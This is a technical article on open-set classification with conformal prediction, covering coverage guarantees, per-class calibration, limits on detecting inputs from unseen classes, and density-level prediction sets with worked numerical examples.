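# Open-set classification: prediction sets when test inputs may belong to classes missing from the training data

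## Prediction sets, coverage and classes missing from the training data

Open-set classification is the task of labelling inputs when some of them belong to classes that had no examples in the training data. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give face recognition as a familiar example in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*. A system matches photographs against a gallery of enrolled people, but some photographs show people who aren't enrolled. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". It computes a score for each enrolled person, rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the name with the highest probability, so it gives a stranger's photograph the name of someone in the gallery.

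A classifier can assign a wrong label with high confidence when an input's class is missing from the training data. Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, trained a classifier on the spectra of seven classes of astronomical transients (objects that brighten or fade over a short time) and tested it on objects from eleven other classes. The classifier labeled 10 of 11 blazars, which are galaxies with a jet pointing at Earth, as cataclysmic variables, which are pairs of stars in which one draws matter from the other. Its mean confidence was 0.79. It also labeled all ten calcium-rich transients in the test as an ordinary class of supernova.

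This kind of confidence measures how well a known class fits relative to the others, so it can be high even when none of them fits. Suppose one measurement separates two equally common classes, the first centred at 0 and the second at 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. An input at −10 lies ten standard deviations from the first class, which practically never produces such a value. The second class is about e⁴⁸ times less likely to produce it, so Bayes' rule gives the first class a probability of almost exactly one. Guan and Tibshirani (2019) show the same effect in two dimensions in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*. Their logistic regression had almost no error on data like its training data, but it confidently put most of a distant cloud of test points into one of its two classes.

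### Sets of labels and what coverage promises

A prediction set is the set of labels that a classifier returns for one input. It may contain one label, several or none. Coverage is the probability that the set contains the true label, averaged over all inputs. The user sets the target coverage by choosing the miss level α, the share of true labels that the method may leave out, so α = 0.05 gives a target of 95%. Returning every label for every input would meet any target, so a useful method also keeps its sets small.

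A class is known if the available data hold at least one labelled example of it, and novel if they hold none; a novel input is one that belongs to a novel class. Class-conditional coverage is the probability of including the true label among inputs of one known class. When all classes are known, as Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, write it out, overall coverage is a weighted sum,

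P(Y ∈ C(X)) = Σ_y p(y) · P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y),

where C(X) is the prediction set for input X, Y is the true label and p(y) is the share of inputs in class y. Common classes dominate the sum. If one class makes up 90% of inputs and has 99% coverage, a second class with the remaining 10% can have coverage as low as 9% and the total still reaches 90%.

Coverage gaps in real data are milder but easy to find. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports results on BBBP, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain. With a 90% coverage target and a random split, overall coverage was 0.906, but coverage for the smaller class, about a quarter of the molecules, was 0.771.

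### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction builds prediction sets with a coverage guarantee around any trained classifier. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the 1990s. The most widely used version splits the labelled data in two. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces it to work by Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002.

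1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data. Keep the other n examples apart as the calibration set.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger the worse label y fits input x. A common choice is minus the classifier's estimated probability of y. Compute the score of every calibration example with its true label.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the cutoff, where the brackets mean rounding up.
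4. For a new input, try each label in turn and keep every label whose score is no larger than the cutoff.

The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the joint distribution of all the points, including the test point, stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed archive. A dataset that combines photographs from last year's cameras with photographs from this year's may not be exchangeable.

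Under exchangeability, when the test input's score with its true label is ranked among the n calibration scores, it is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1 (ties aside). The method keeps the true label whenever this rank is k or lower, which happens with probability k/(n + 1), and k was chosen to make this at least 1 − α. This coverage guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, but the prediction sets will be large.

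The conformal p-value expresses the same procedure as a test. For a candidate label y it is

p_y = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

that is, the rank of the test score counted from the worst-fitting end, divided by n + 1. The prediction set consists of the labels with p_y > α. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give an interpretation that suits novel classes well: the set holds exactly those labels for which a test does not reject the hypothesis that the calibration data and the new input, with that label attached, are exchangeable. If the test rejects for every known label, no known label makes the new input look like one more draw from the same source.

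The method cannot exclude any label if the calibration set is too small. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so every label passes when α is below that number. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats this as the trivial case of its coverage theorem, in which the cutoff is infinite and the prediction set contains every label.

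### Comparing each class with its own examples

Pooled calibration uses one cutoff for all classes, so coverage can differ between classes, as it does in the molecule data. Per-class calibration instead sets a separate cutoff for each label y, using only the scores of calibration examples from class y. If there are n_y of these, the cutoff is their score in position ⌈(1 − α)(n_y + 1)⌉. The inputs x whose score s(x, y) passes this cutoff form the acceptance region of class y, and the prediction set lists the classes whose regions contain the input. The ranking argument applies within each class, so every known class has class-conditional coverage of at least 1 − α.

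If a class has 20 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the cutoff is the 19th smallest of the 20 scores, because adding the test input makes 21 and 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19. The prediction set for a new member of the class includes the correct label if the member's score is among the 19 lowest of the 21. Average coverage is 19/21, or about 0.905.

That average is taken over repeated draws of the 20 examples as well as over test inputs, but a user has only one draw. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent data and scores without ties, the coverage a particular calibration set will deliver on future inputs follows a Beta distribution. Here it is Beta(19, 2), which has a standard deviation of about 0.06. About 39% of draws give a true coverage below 0.90, and about 7% give one below 0.80. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation falls to about 0.009. *Scaling Full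 Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) also warns about small calibration sets in image classification.

A cautious user can instead set the cutoff at the largest of the 20 scores, which cuts the chance of coverage below 0.90 from 39% to about 12%. But this widens the acceptance region to include even the most unusual known example, so more novel inputs can fall inside it.

Rare classes cause a worse problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the per-class method always includes a label with fewer than roughly 1/α calibration examples, which means fewer than nine at α = 0.1 and fewer than 19 at α = 0.05. Filling the sets with rare labels is a nuisance in ordinary classification, but it disables open-set classification, because a single class with eight examples puts its label into every set at α = 0.1, so no set can be empty, however strange the input. A face gallery with five photographs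 per person has this problem.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer macro-coverage, the unweighted average of the class-conditional coverages, as a compromise between overall and class-conditional coverage. It gives rare classes more weight than overall coverage does and requires less data than class-conditional coverage, but it does not guarantee coverage for any particular class.

### A set of known labels cannot contain a new one

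Let π, the novel share, be the fraction of test inputs that are novel. A prediction set that can hold only known labels misses the true label of every novel input, and so

overall coverage ≤ 1 − π.

If a tenth of test inputs belong to classes missing from the training data, prediction sets that contain only training classes can cover at most 90% of inputs. No choice of classifier, score or cutoff will bring overall coverage to 95%. For inputs from the missing classes, raising the cutoff only adds more wrong labels to the set.

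One approach, taken by Guan and Tibshirani, is to give up overall coverage, guarantee class-conditional coverage for the known classes, and interpret an empty prediction set as a sign that the input belongs to none of them. The other, taken by Xie and colleagues, is to add a symbol to the label set, the joker (⊛), which stands for every label not yet observed. A prediction set for a novel input then counts as correct if it contains the joker.

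The first guarantee covers only enrolled people, while the second also covers strangers. Suppose 1,000 people come to the door, 900 of them enrolled and 100 strangers, and α = 0.05. Under the first guarantee, the prediction sets contain the right name for at least 855 of the 900 enrolled people on average. The method might return empty sets for all 100 strangers or for none of them. Under the second guarantee, at least 950 of the 1,000 sets are correct on average. A method could meet this guarantee while missing half of the strangers, as long as it got everybody else right. It could also meet it by adding the joker, the label for unseen classes, to nearly every set, which would be of little use to the guard. Neither guarantee determines the detection rate, the share of novel inputs that the method rejects or marks as new.

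The outputs also have different meanings. An empty set means that every known class has been rejected, while a set with two known classes and the joker means that the input may belong to either of those classes or to one missing from the training data.

### What an empty set means

Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, distinguish two reasons for declining to name a class. A prediction set with two labels leads to an ambiguity rejection, because both labels fit too well to choose between them. If no label fits well enough, the set is empty and the input is rejected as a novelty. This happens exactly when the largest p-value over all the labels, called the credibility of the input, is no greater than α.

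An empty prediction set always counts as an error toward the allowed rate α, because it omits the true label. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) infers that if α = 0.2 and 20% of inputs receive empty sets, those sets account for all the allowed errors, so most of the remaining predictions should be correct. This inference requires test inputs that are exchangeable with the calibration data. If some test inputs belong to classes missing from the training data, they might account for all the empty sets, and the non-empty sets given to inputs from known classes could still omit the true label at the full allowed rate of 20%.

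The score determines how strongly an empty prediction set suggests that an input belongs to a missing class. If the score is the negative of the estimated probability and there is one pooled cutoff, a set is empty only when every label's probability is below some threshold. A blazar with an estimated probability of 0.79 of being a cataclysmic variable therefore gets a label at any threshold below 0.79. With two classes, the top probability is always at least one half, so a threshold below one half never produces an empty set.

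APS, a popular score that adds up probabilities from the most likely label down to the candidate label, can behave even less intuitively. It usually multiplies the candidate's own probability by a random number between 0 and 1, so the top label's score is just that product. With a cutoff of 0.95, a top label with probability 0.99 is excluded about 4% of the time, while one with probability 0.40 is never excluded. Empty sets therefore occur on the inputs where the classifier is most confident.

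The molecule data fit this account. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* compares the coverage of APS sets with and without a rule that adds the top class to any empty set. On the random split, 2.6% of sets were empty, and filling them raised coverage from 0.906 to 0.930. On a split whose calibration and test molecules had chemical frameworks absent from training, 5.3% were empty, and filling them raised coverage from 0.901 to 0.952. The rise in coverage equals the share of all inputs that had an empty set and a correct top class, so the top class was correct for more than nine in ten of the empty sets on each split. The task has only two classes, both known, so it would have been wrong to treat any of these empty sets as a sign of a new class.

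A score that measures how typical the input is of each class does better on the earlier example with classes centred at 0 and 4. At α = 0.05, the acceptance regions run from −1.96 to 1.96 and from 2.04 to 5.96. The input at −10 lies outside both and correctly receives an empty set. An input at 2.00 also receives an empty set because it falls in the narrow gap between the regions, even though it is more ambiguous than unusual.

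Some methods remove empty sets on purpose. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) calls the inputs that receive them a null region and fills it either by using an ordinary classifier to label those inputs or by loosening the class thresholds step by step until every input has at least one label. Both approaches are sensible when every class is known, but they remove the empty sets that could signal an input from a missing class. It is worth checking whether off-the-shelf conformal software has such a rule before using it for open-set work.

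### Two ways for a class to be missing

A class may be missing from the training data because there are many classes and most are rare. A botanist who samples a forest plot by plot will find new species for years, even though the forest stays the same and the data are exchangeable. Here the labelled data give information about the missing classes, because a sample with many species seen only once suggests that others remain unseen, and new species usually turn up less often as the sample grows. Xie and colleagues show that in this setting, the coverage lost by ordinary conformal sets is at most the probability that the next label is new.

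A class may also be missing because the world has changed: a new disease appears, or the door camera moves to another building. Guan and Tibshirani model this as a mixture. In the notation used here, the density of test inputs is

f_test(x) = Σ_k w_k f_k(x) + π e(x),

where f_k is the density of known class k, w_k is its share at test time, which may differ from its share in training, and e is the density of the novel inputs. Test inputs are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set, and the pooled guarantee lapses. The per-class guarantee survives, because it compares members of class k only with other members of class k and so needs f_k alone to stay the same. But labelled data from before the change hold no information about π or e, and collecting more of them does not help.

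The wording of guarantees can obscure this distinction. Sasli and colleagues describe the calibration of their spectral classifier as valid under arbitrary distribution shift, provided that the calibration set remains exchangeable. But a shift between calibration and deployment can break exchangeability with the test inputs, so this condition removes most of the claimed guarantee.

Three related tasks overlap with this one, and people often use their names interchangeably. In open-set recognition, a system classifies inputs from the known classes and recognises those that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input comes from the distribution that produced the training data, whatever its class. A photograph of an enrolled person taken through a cracked lens may therefore count as out of distribution even though the person belongs to a known class. Anomaly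 detection identifies inputs that are unusual relative to a reference collection, often without class labels.

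## How keeping known classes limits the rejection of new ones

Per-class calibration does not control how many novel inputs fall outside a known class's acceptance region, because that number depends on where those inputs lie. With one known class, the problem has the form of a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that an input x comes from the known class, with density f, and the alternative is that it comes from a novel class, with density e. The false alarm rate, which is the share of known inputs marked as new, may be at most α. A method can therefore leave a share α of the known class outside the region, and it should choose which part to leave out so that the region excludes as many novel inputs as possible.

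### The best trade-off for one known class

If the input space is divided into tiny cells, rejecting the cell around x removes a share of the known class proportional to f(x) and a share of the novel class proportional to e(x). The best rule, given by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, rejects cells in order of the ratio e(x)/f(x), highest first, and stops when the rejected cells hold a share α of the known class. Any other rule that rejects the same share of the known class replaces some of these cells with cells that have a lower ratio, so it cannot reject more of the novel class.

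Suppose there is one measurement, which follows N(0,1) in the known class and N(2,1) in the novel class, where N(m,1) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. The ratio is

e(x)/f(x) = exp(2x − 2),

which rises with x, so the best rule rejects every input above some cutoff z. For α = 0.05 the cutoff is 1.645, because a known input exceeds that value 5% of the time. A novel input exceeds it with probability Φ(2 − 1.645) = 0.64, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0,1). If the novel class is centred at d instead of 2, the detection rate is Φ(d − z).

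| Miss level α | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.997 |

These detection rates are upper limits. With d = 2 and α = 0.05, no classifier or score computed from this measurement can detect more than 64% of the novel inputs. To detect more, a user has to accept lower coverage of the known class or find a measurement that separates the classes better. Each further reduction in coverage improves detection by less. With d = 2, raising α from 0.01 to 0.02 adds more than ten percentage points of detection, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds fewer than two.

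### The best rule depends on the unknown class

The ratio contains e, which cannot be learned from the labelled data. A common substitute is to reject inputs where the known density f is low. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show that this rule is best if novel inputs are spread evenly over the region where the known class occurs. They argue that most work on novelty detection relies on this assumption without stating it.

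In the example, the low-density rule rejects inputs below −1.96 as well as above 1.96. It uses half of its allowance on the left tail, where there are almost no novel inputs, so it detects 52% of them, compared with 64% for the one-sided rule. But if the novel class is centred at −2 instead, the one-sided rule detects about one novel input in 7,500, while the low-density rule still detects 52%.

Both rules do worse when the novel class sits in the middle of the known one. If the novel class is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the low-density rule detects fewer than one in 10,000 of its members. The Neyman–Pearson rule, which in this case rejects a thin strip around 0, detects only about 10%. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a single novelty in a region of high known density will look like a known input. Many novelties together would show up as an unexpected concentration,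 so methods that estimate the density ratio from a batch of unlabelled test inputs can do better.

The difficulty remains even with a perfect estimate of f. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) consider detectors that reduce each input to a single score, computed from the exact distribution of the known data. They prove that, under a mild technical condition, every such detector has some novel distributions for which its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. They construct one by keeping the distribution of the score unchanged and rearranging the inputs that share a score. For example, suppose the known class is a round cloud in two dimensions and the score is its density, which depends only on distance from the centre. A novel class with the same distribution of distances, but with all its points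 in one direction, has the same distribution of scores as the known class, although a detector that used direction would find it easily.

Zhang and colleagues also show that a wrong model of the known class can detect more novel inputs than the true one when the known and novel classes overlap, so a better fit to the known data does not guarantee better detection. In the one-dimensional example, a model that wrongly centres the known class at −5 ranks almost all inputs by how far to the right they lie. When calibrated on real members of the class, it keeps 95% coverage and detects 64% of the novel inputs, compared with 52% for the true density.

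### More known classes leave less room to reject

An input is rejected, meaning its prediction set is empty, only if it lies outside the acceptance region of every known class. Suppose a novel input has probability 0.1 of falling inside each region, independently of the others. With ten classes, it falls outside all of them with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With 100 classes, the probability is about one in 38,000. Rejecting at least half of the novel inputs with 100 classes would require each region to contain no more than 0.7% of them.

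The independence assumption is only for illustration. The detection rate is 90% if all ten regions contain the same tenth of the novel inputs, and zero if they contain ten non-overlapping tenths. Real classes tend to lie somewhere in between. An unfamiliar breed of dog may fall inside the regions of several known breeds but rarely inside the region for lorries, so the number of similar known classes matters more than the total number of known classes. For inputs that remain novel, adding another acceptance region can lower the detection rate but never raise it.

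Testing a point against many known classes doesn't raise the rate of false alarms here, although running many tests usually does. A member of class k receives an empty set only if every known class's region excludes it. Class k's own region does so with probability at most α, and requiring the other regions to exclude it too can only make an empty set less likely. The bound of α holds for each known class, so it also holds for any mixture of them, however many there are.

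The actual false alarm rate can be far below α. For example, suppose α = 0.05, there are ten classes, and an input excluded from its own class's region still falls inside each of the other nine with probability 0.1, independently. Then only 1.9% of known inputs get an empty set, and another 3.1% get a set containing only wrong labels. As the number of classes grows, the false alarm and detection rates both fall toward zero, so a low false alarm rate alone is weak evidence of how well the method works.

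The region for each known class can leave out at most a fraction α of that class, and this allowance goes toward excluding the other known classes as well as novel ones. Guan and Tibshirani show that the problem of making prediction sets as small as possible on test inputs, with coverage of at least 1 − α for every known class, can be solved separately for each class. The region for class k should keep the inputs where f_k(x) is highest relative to the density of all test inputs. Wang and Qiao (2022), in *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, point out that this is a Neyman–Pearson problem with class k as the null and the whole test distribution, including the other known classes, as the alternative.

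Keeping other known classes out of a class's region can greatly reduce the share of novel inputs that the region excludes. Suppose the example with a known class at 0 and a novel class at 2 also has a second known class, centred at −2. If the second class and the novel class are equally common, the best region for the class at 0 runs from −1.96 to 1.96 and excludes 52% of the novel inputs. If the second class is forty times as common as the novel class, the region runs from about −1.65 to 3.49 and excludes only 7% of the novel inputs, because nearly all of the allowance is used to keep the second class out. A method designed to keep prediction sets small on average may therefore be bad at detecting rare new classes.

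### Novel inputs that look the same as known ones

If known and novel inputs have the same feature distribution, every detector's detection rate equals its false alarm rate. This is because a detector's decision depends only on the features (and perhaps a random number), so it marks the same share of both groups as new. For example, suppose an enrolled person has an unenrolled identical twin, and photographs of the two have the same distribution. A door camera that rejects 5% of the enrolled twin's photographs will also reject 5% of the other twin's.

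Ngnie (2026), in *CP-POL + PPI*, gives a version of this result for conformal prediction with an incomplete label list. He compares two situations with identical features, one with novel inputs and one without, and states that any detector must be wrong with probability at least one half in one of them. If this probability means the share of inputs the detector gets wrong, the claim holds only when at least half of the inputs in the second situation are novel. For example, if 10% of them are novel, a detector that never marks anything as new is wrong on 10% of inputs in that situation and on none in the other. The equality of detection and false alarm rates, however, holds for any share of novel inputs.

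When the two distributions differ only partly, the same argument gives a bound. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities that they assign to any one set of inputs. Ngnie's lemma implies that

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + total variation distance.

The total variation distance between N(0,1) and N(2,1) is 0.68. If the means are only half a standard deviation apart, the distance is 0.20, so a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can detect at most 25% of the novel inputs.

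These limits apply to the data the detector receives, and earlier processing can reduce the separation between classes but never increase it. Suppose two known classes differ in their first measurement and a novel class differs from one of them only in its second. A classifier can separate the known classes without using the second measurement. If the classifier discards that measurement, its outputs have the same distribution for the novel class and the known class it resembles. A detector that uses only those outputs cannot distinguish the two classes, even if the original inputs were easy to tell apart.

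### When detection can be learned

The Neyman–Pearson curve assumes that both densities are known. Learning theory covers the more realistic case where an algorithm sees only examples from known classes. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues consider collections of possible distribution pairs, each with one distribution for known classes and one for novel classes. Detection is learnable for a collection if a single algorithm, given enough examples from known classes, gets close to the lowest achievable error for every pair in it. The number of examples required must not depend on which pair is the true one.

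They find a condition that must hold for this to be possible. For every novel share π, the lowest error on the mixture has to equal the weighted average of the lowest errors on its two parts:

min[(1 − π)·R_known + π·R_novel] = (1 − π)·min R_known + π·min R_novel,

where R is the error rate of a classifier and each minimum runs over the available classifiers. In other words, a single classifier must be able to do as well as possible on known and novel inputs at the same time.

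Overlap breaks this condition. In the example with N(0,1) and N(2,1), accepting everything gives no errors on known inputs and rejecting everything gives none on novel inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But when half the inputs are novel, the best single cutoff is 1 and its error is 16%. When a tenth are novel, the best cutoff is about 2.1. The labelled data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to choose the right cutoff. Detection is therefore not learnable over all possible worlds, except with a trivial set of classifiers.

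A detector can fail this demanding standard and still be useful. For example, the 64% detection rate at α = 0.05 is for two classes that overlap. Fang and colleagues also conjecture that detection may be learnable in some overlapping cases when there are several known classes.

Ruling out overlap is not always enough either. For neural networks with a suitable architecture, Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable over all non-overlapping worlds if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but this helps little in practice. The number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has about 7,400 digits, and in the worst case an unseen image could belong to a known class or a new one. Results are more encouraging for narrower collections, such as worlds in which the densities stay within fixed bounds and some available classifier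 makes no errors.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the analysis to AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random novel input as more unusual than a random known one, with ties counting one half. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff or on the share of novel inputs, but similar impossibility results still hold. They recommend designing different detectors for different settings rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

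Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the required number of examples depend on the true world. Even then, the absence of overlap does not guarantee learnability. Any finite sample leaves gaps between its points, and each gap may contain unseen known inputs or all of the novel ones. A classifier that accepts inputs in the gaps may miss every novel input, while one that rejects them may reject most known inputs. They show that no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π) in all non-overlapping worlds. At π = 0.1 this bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error of a classifier that never marks anything as new.

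### Assumptions that make detection possible

If every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from the region of the known classes, an algorithm can draw a ball of radius τ around each known example and accept only inputs inside a ball. This rejects every novel input and, with enough examples, accepts nearly all known ones. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this works, and that the number of examples needed has a fixed upper limit if the region of the known classes also has a known maximum diameter.

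That number can be enormous. If known inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ = 0.1, covering the cube takes nearly four billion balls. Inputs that vary in only a few directions need far fewer, which may help explain why distance-based detectors can work on real data.

An assumption about smoothness can replace one about distance. If the novel density cannot change faster than a known rate, and it is zero at every known example, it must be small near those examples, so small balls around them contain few novel inputs. A limit on how fast the known density changes also works, with a rule that accepts regions of high estimated density. Assuming that the known class has a convex shape is of limited help. In two dimensions, a known class might have almost all of its members on the edge of a disc. The polygon that joins any finite number of examples then misses nearly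 all of the edge, and so nearly all of the class.

Ngnie makes assumptions about scores instead of inputs. His score is one minus the classifier's highest probability, and the method marks an input as new when the score exceeds a threshold t and the prediction set is empty. His margin assumption is that every novel input has a score of at least τ. He concludes that if t is below τ, the method detects all novel inputs and overall coverage is at least 1 − α. The cutoff for known labels must also be below τ, because otherwise a novel input could receive a known label and the method would not mark it as new.

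Such a margin excludes more known inputs when the classifier's mistakes are confident. In Sasli and colleagues' study, the mislabelled blazars had a mean confidence of 0.79, so at least one had a score of 0.21 or lower. A threshold low enough to reject them all would also reject every known input whose highest probability is below 0.79.

Ngnie's weaker assumption is that, above some score, the novel density is at least λ times the known density, with λ greater than 1. Adding up both densities beyond the threshold gives

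detection rate ≥ λ × false alarm rate.

This bound is the first step of his proof and is stronger than the one in his theorem. With λ = 10 and a 5% false alarm rate, it guarantees 50% detection, while the theorem's formula gives 34%. Both can understate the detection rate, because the ratio may keep rising beyond the threshold. In the normal example, the ratio at the 5% cutoff is 3.6, which guarantees 18% detection, but the actual rate is 64%.

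Known-class data cannot confirm any of these assumptions, because a labelled sample is equally probable whether the novel class is far from the known classes, close to them or identical to one of them. Ngnie suggests comparing the scores of calibration examples with those of an unlabelled pool. A difference is a useful warning of novel inputs, but a change in the proportions of the known classes can also cause one. If there is no difference, novel inputs may still be present and have the same scores as known ones.

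Researchers can also withhold some known classes and treat them as novel, but this measures detection only for those classes. Ngnie did this with CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, by training a network on 80 classes and withholding 20. At a target false alarm rate of 5%, the score based on the highest probability detected 13.6% of the withheld images. An energy score, which uses the network's outputs before they become probabilities, detected 15.1%. Two normally distributed classes with means about 0.6 standard deviations apart would give similar rates. Coverage of the known classes was about 86%, short of the 90% target.

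## Accepting or rejecting each class from training data alone

Without novel inputs to learn from, a method has to decide where each known class ends using only labelled examples of the known classes. Most classifiers already produce a number that looks suited to the task, the probability of each class given the input. By Bayes' rule it is

P(k | x) = p(k) f_k(x) / f(x),

where f_k is the density of class k, p(k) is its share of the training data, and f is the density of the training data as a whole. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, object to the denominator. Dividing by f(x) removes the information about how unusual the input is, and that information is what novelty detection needs.

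### Class probabilities far from the data

Two-class logistic regression becomes more confident as inputs move away from the boundary between the classes, even beyond the training data. The model makes the logarithm of the odds a linear function of the input, so each unit of distance from the boundary multiplies the odds by the same factor. If the probability of class 1 is 95% at one unit, the odds are 19 to 1 there, 361 to 1 at two units, and about 2.5 million to 1 at five. This is why the model in Guan and Tibshirani's illustration confidently labeled a distant cloud of test points. They also drew an ellipse around each class, containing 95% of its members, and the cloud fell outside the ellipses.

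Many neural networks can assign a probability near 1 to one class even when the input is far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, study networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input that moves outwards along a straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, each class's output changes at a constant rate, the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit, and the leading class's probability tends to 1. They prove this for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical coefficients in a region. Dividing all the outputs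 by a fixed number, a common way to correct overconfidence, slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It also doesn't hold for every architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on the training examples, give every class nearly the same probability far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network's outputs and proves that, far from the data, this class dominates the original ones.

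### Density-level sets

The alternative is to use f_k(x) itself, which is high where class k often produces inputs like x. A density-level set contains the inputs where the density exceeds some cutoff. Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011), in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*, combined such sets with conformal prediction for a single unlabelled sample, and Hechtlinger and colleagues applied the idea to each class separately. Their method uses one part of the labelled examples of class k to estimate f_k, for example with a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on every example and averages the bumps. It uses the other part to set the cutoff by per-class calibration, with the negative of the estimated density as the score. The cutoff is the ⌊α(n_k + 1)⌋-th lowest estimated density in this second part, where the brackets mean rounding down. The prediction set contains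 every class whose estimated density at the input is at least that class's cutoff, and every known class has coverage of at least 1 − α.

Hechtlinger and colleagues claim this guarantee for every sample size, but they set the cutoff at the α quantile without the "+ 1". With 20 calibration examples and α = 0.1, this lowers the average coverage from 19/21 to 18/21, or 0.857.

The coverage doesn't require a good density estimate. Lei and colleagues show this on 20 points from a mixture of two normal distributions, estimating the density with bumps of different widths. Every width gives a valid region, but bumps that are too narrow or too wide make the region larger. Hechtlinger and colleagues add that the method uses only the order in which the estimate ranks inputs, which may be why it can work with thousands of features, where accurate density estimation is infeasible.

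Each class has its own density and cutoff, so adding a class doesn't require retraining the others. An operator could enrol a new person in the face gallery by fitting one more density, but would still need enough photographs of that person to calibrate it.

### Why the regions have the smallest total volume

If the true density f_k is known, the density-level set is the smallest region with the required coverage. The reasoning is the same as for the Neyman–Pearson rule, with volume in place of the share of novel inputs. Replacing part of the region with an outside area that holds the same share of the class takes more volume, because the density is lower outside the region.

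For N(0,1) and α = 0.05, the density-level set runs from −1.96 to 1.96, a length of 3.92. An interval that leaves out 1% on the left and 4% on the right runs from −2.33 to 1.75, a length of 4.08. With several classes, the total volume is the sum of the regions' volumes, so choosing the smallest region for each class minimises the total.

### Experiments on images

Hechtlinger and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They described each image by 2,048 features from a trained network and fitted a separate density to each class. Choosing the class with the highest density gave the right label for 72.1% of validation images, compared with 79% for the network that supplied the features. This is a good result given that each density was fitted without data from the other classes. The prediction sets were less impressive. At 50% coverage they averaged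 2.7 labels, and 25.2% were empty, although every image belonged to a known class.

The method returned empty sets for all 100 images of random noise at α = 0.01, but noise is an easy case. Inception-v4, an ordinary classifier, gave its top label for the noise, "kite", an average probability of only 0.08, so a simple threshold on the highest probability would probably have rejected these images too.

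Eleven Jackson Pollock paintings were a harder test because Inception-v4 assigned seven of them to classes such as "spider web" or "poncho" with probability above 0.5. The density-level method rejected all eleven at α = 0.5, but at that level it also returns an empty set for a quarter of known images. It needed α = 0.55 to reject a photograph of a boxing match, a subject missing from ImageNet. These results show that the densities contain information about whether an image belongs to a new class, but they don't establish a useful detection rate at 90% or 95% coverage.

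A separate experiment kept the classes the same but changed the source of the images. A network that predicted gender from photographs was right for 96.3% of held-out images from CelebA, its training collection, but for only 57.7% of images from IMDB-Wiki, where faces vary more in pose. On CelebA, density-level sets built on the network's features had coverage close to 1 − α, and almost all their errors were empty sets. On IMDB-Wiki the coverage guarantee no longer applied, and many sets contained both labels at low α or were empty at high α. Those empty sets are false alarms by the definition used here, because the classes are known, but a user could still take them as a sign that the photographs have changed.

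### Two classes that differ in one measurement

Density-level sets can fail even when the classes are easy to separate and the densities are known exactly. Guan and Tibshirani give an example in which each input has ten measurements. The two classes are well separated on the first measurement and follow the same standard normal distribution on the other nine. The method returns both labels for many inputs, especially those from class 2.

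A simplified version shows why. Let all ten measurements be independent N(0,1) in class 1, and let class 2 differ only in having a first measurement very close to 3. The density of class 1 depends only on the distance from its centre, so its 95% region is a ball of inputs whose squared measurements add up to at most 18.3. In class 2, the first measurement contributes about 9 to that sum. The other nine contribute 9 on average and stay below the remaining 9.3 about 59% of the time, so the region for class 1 contains about 59% of class 2. A region based on the first measurement alone, from −1.96 to 1.96, would exclude all of class 2.

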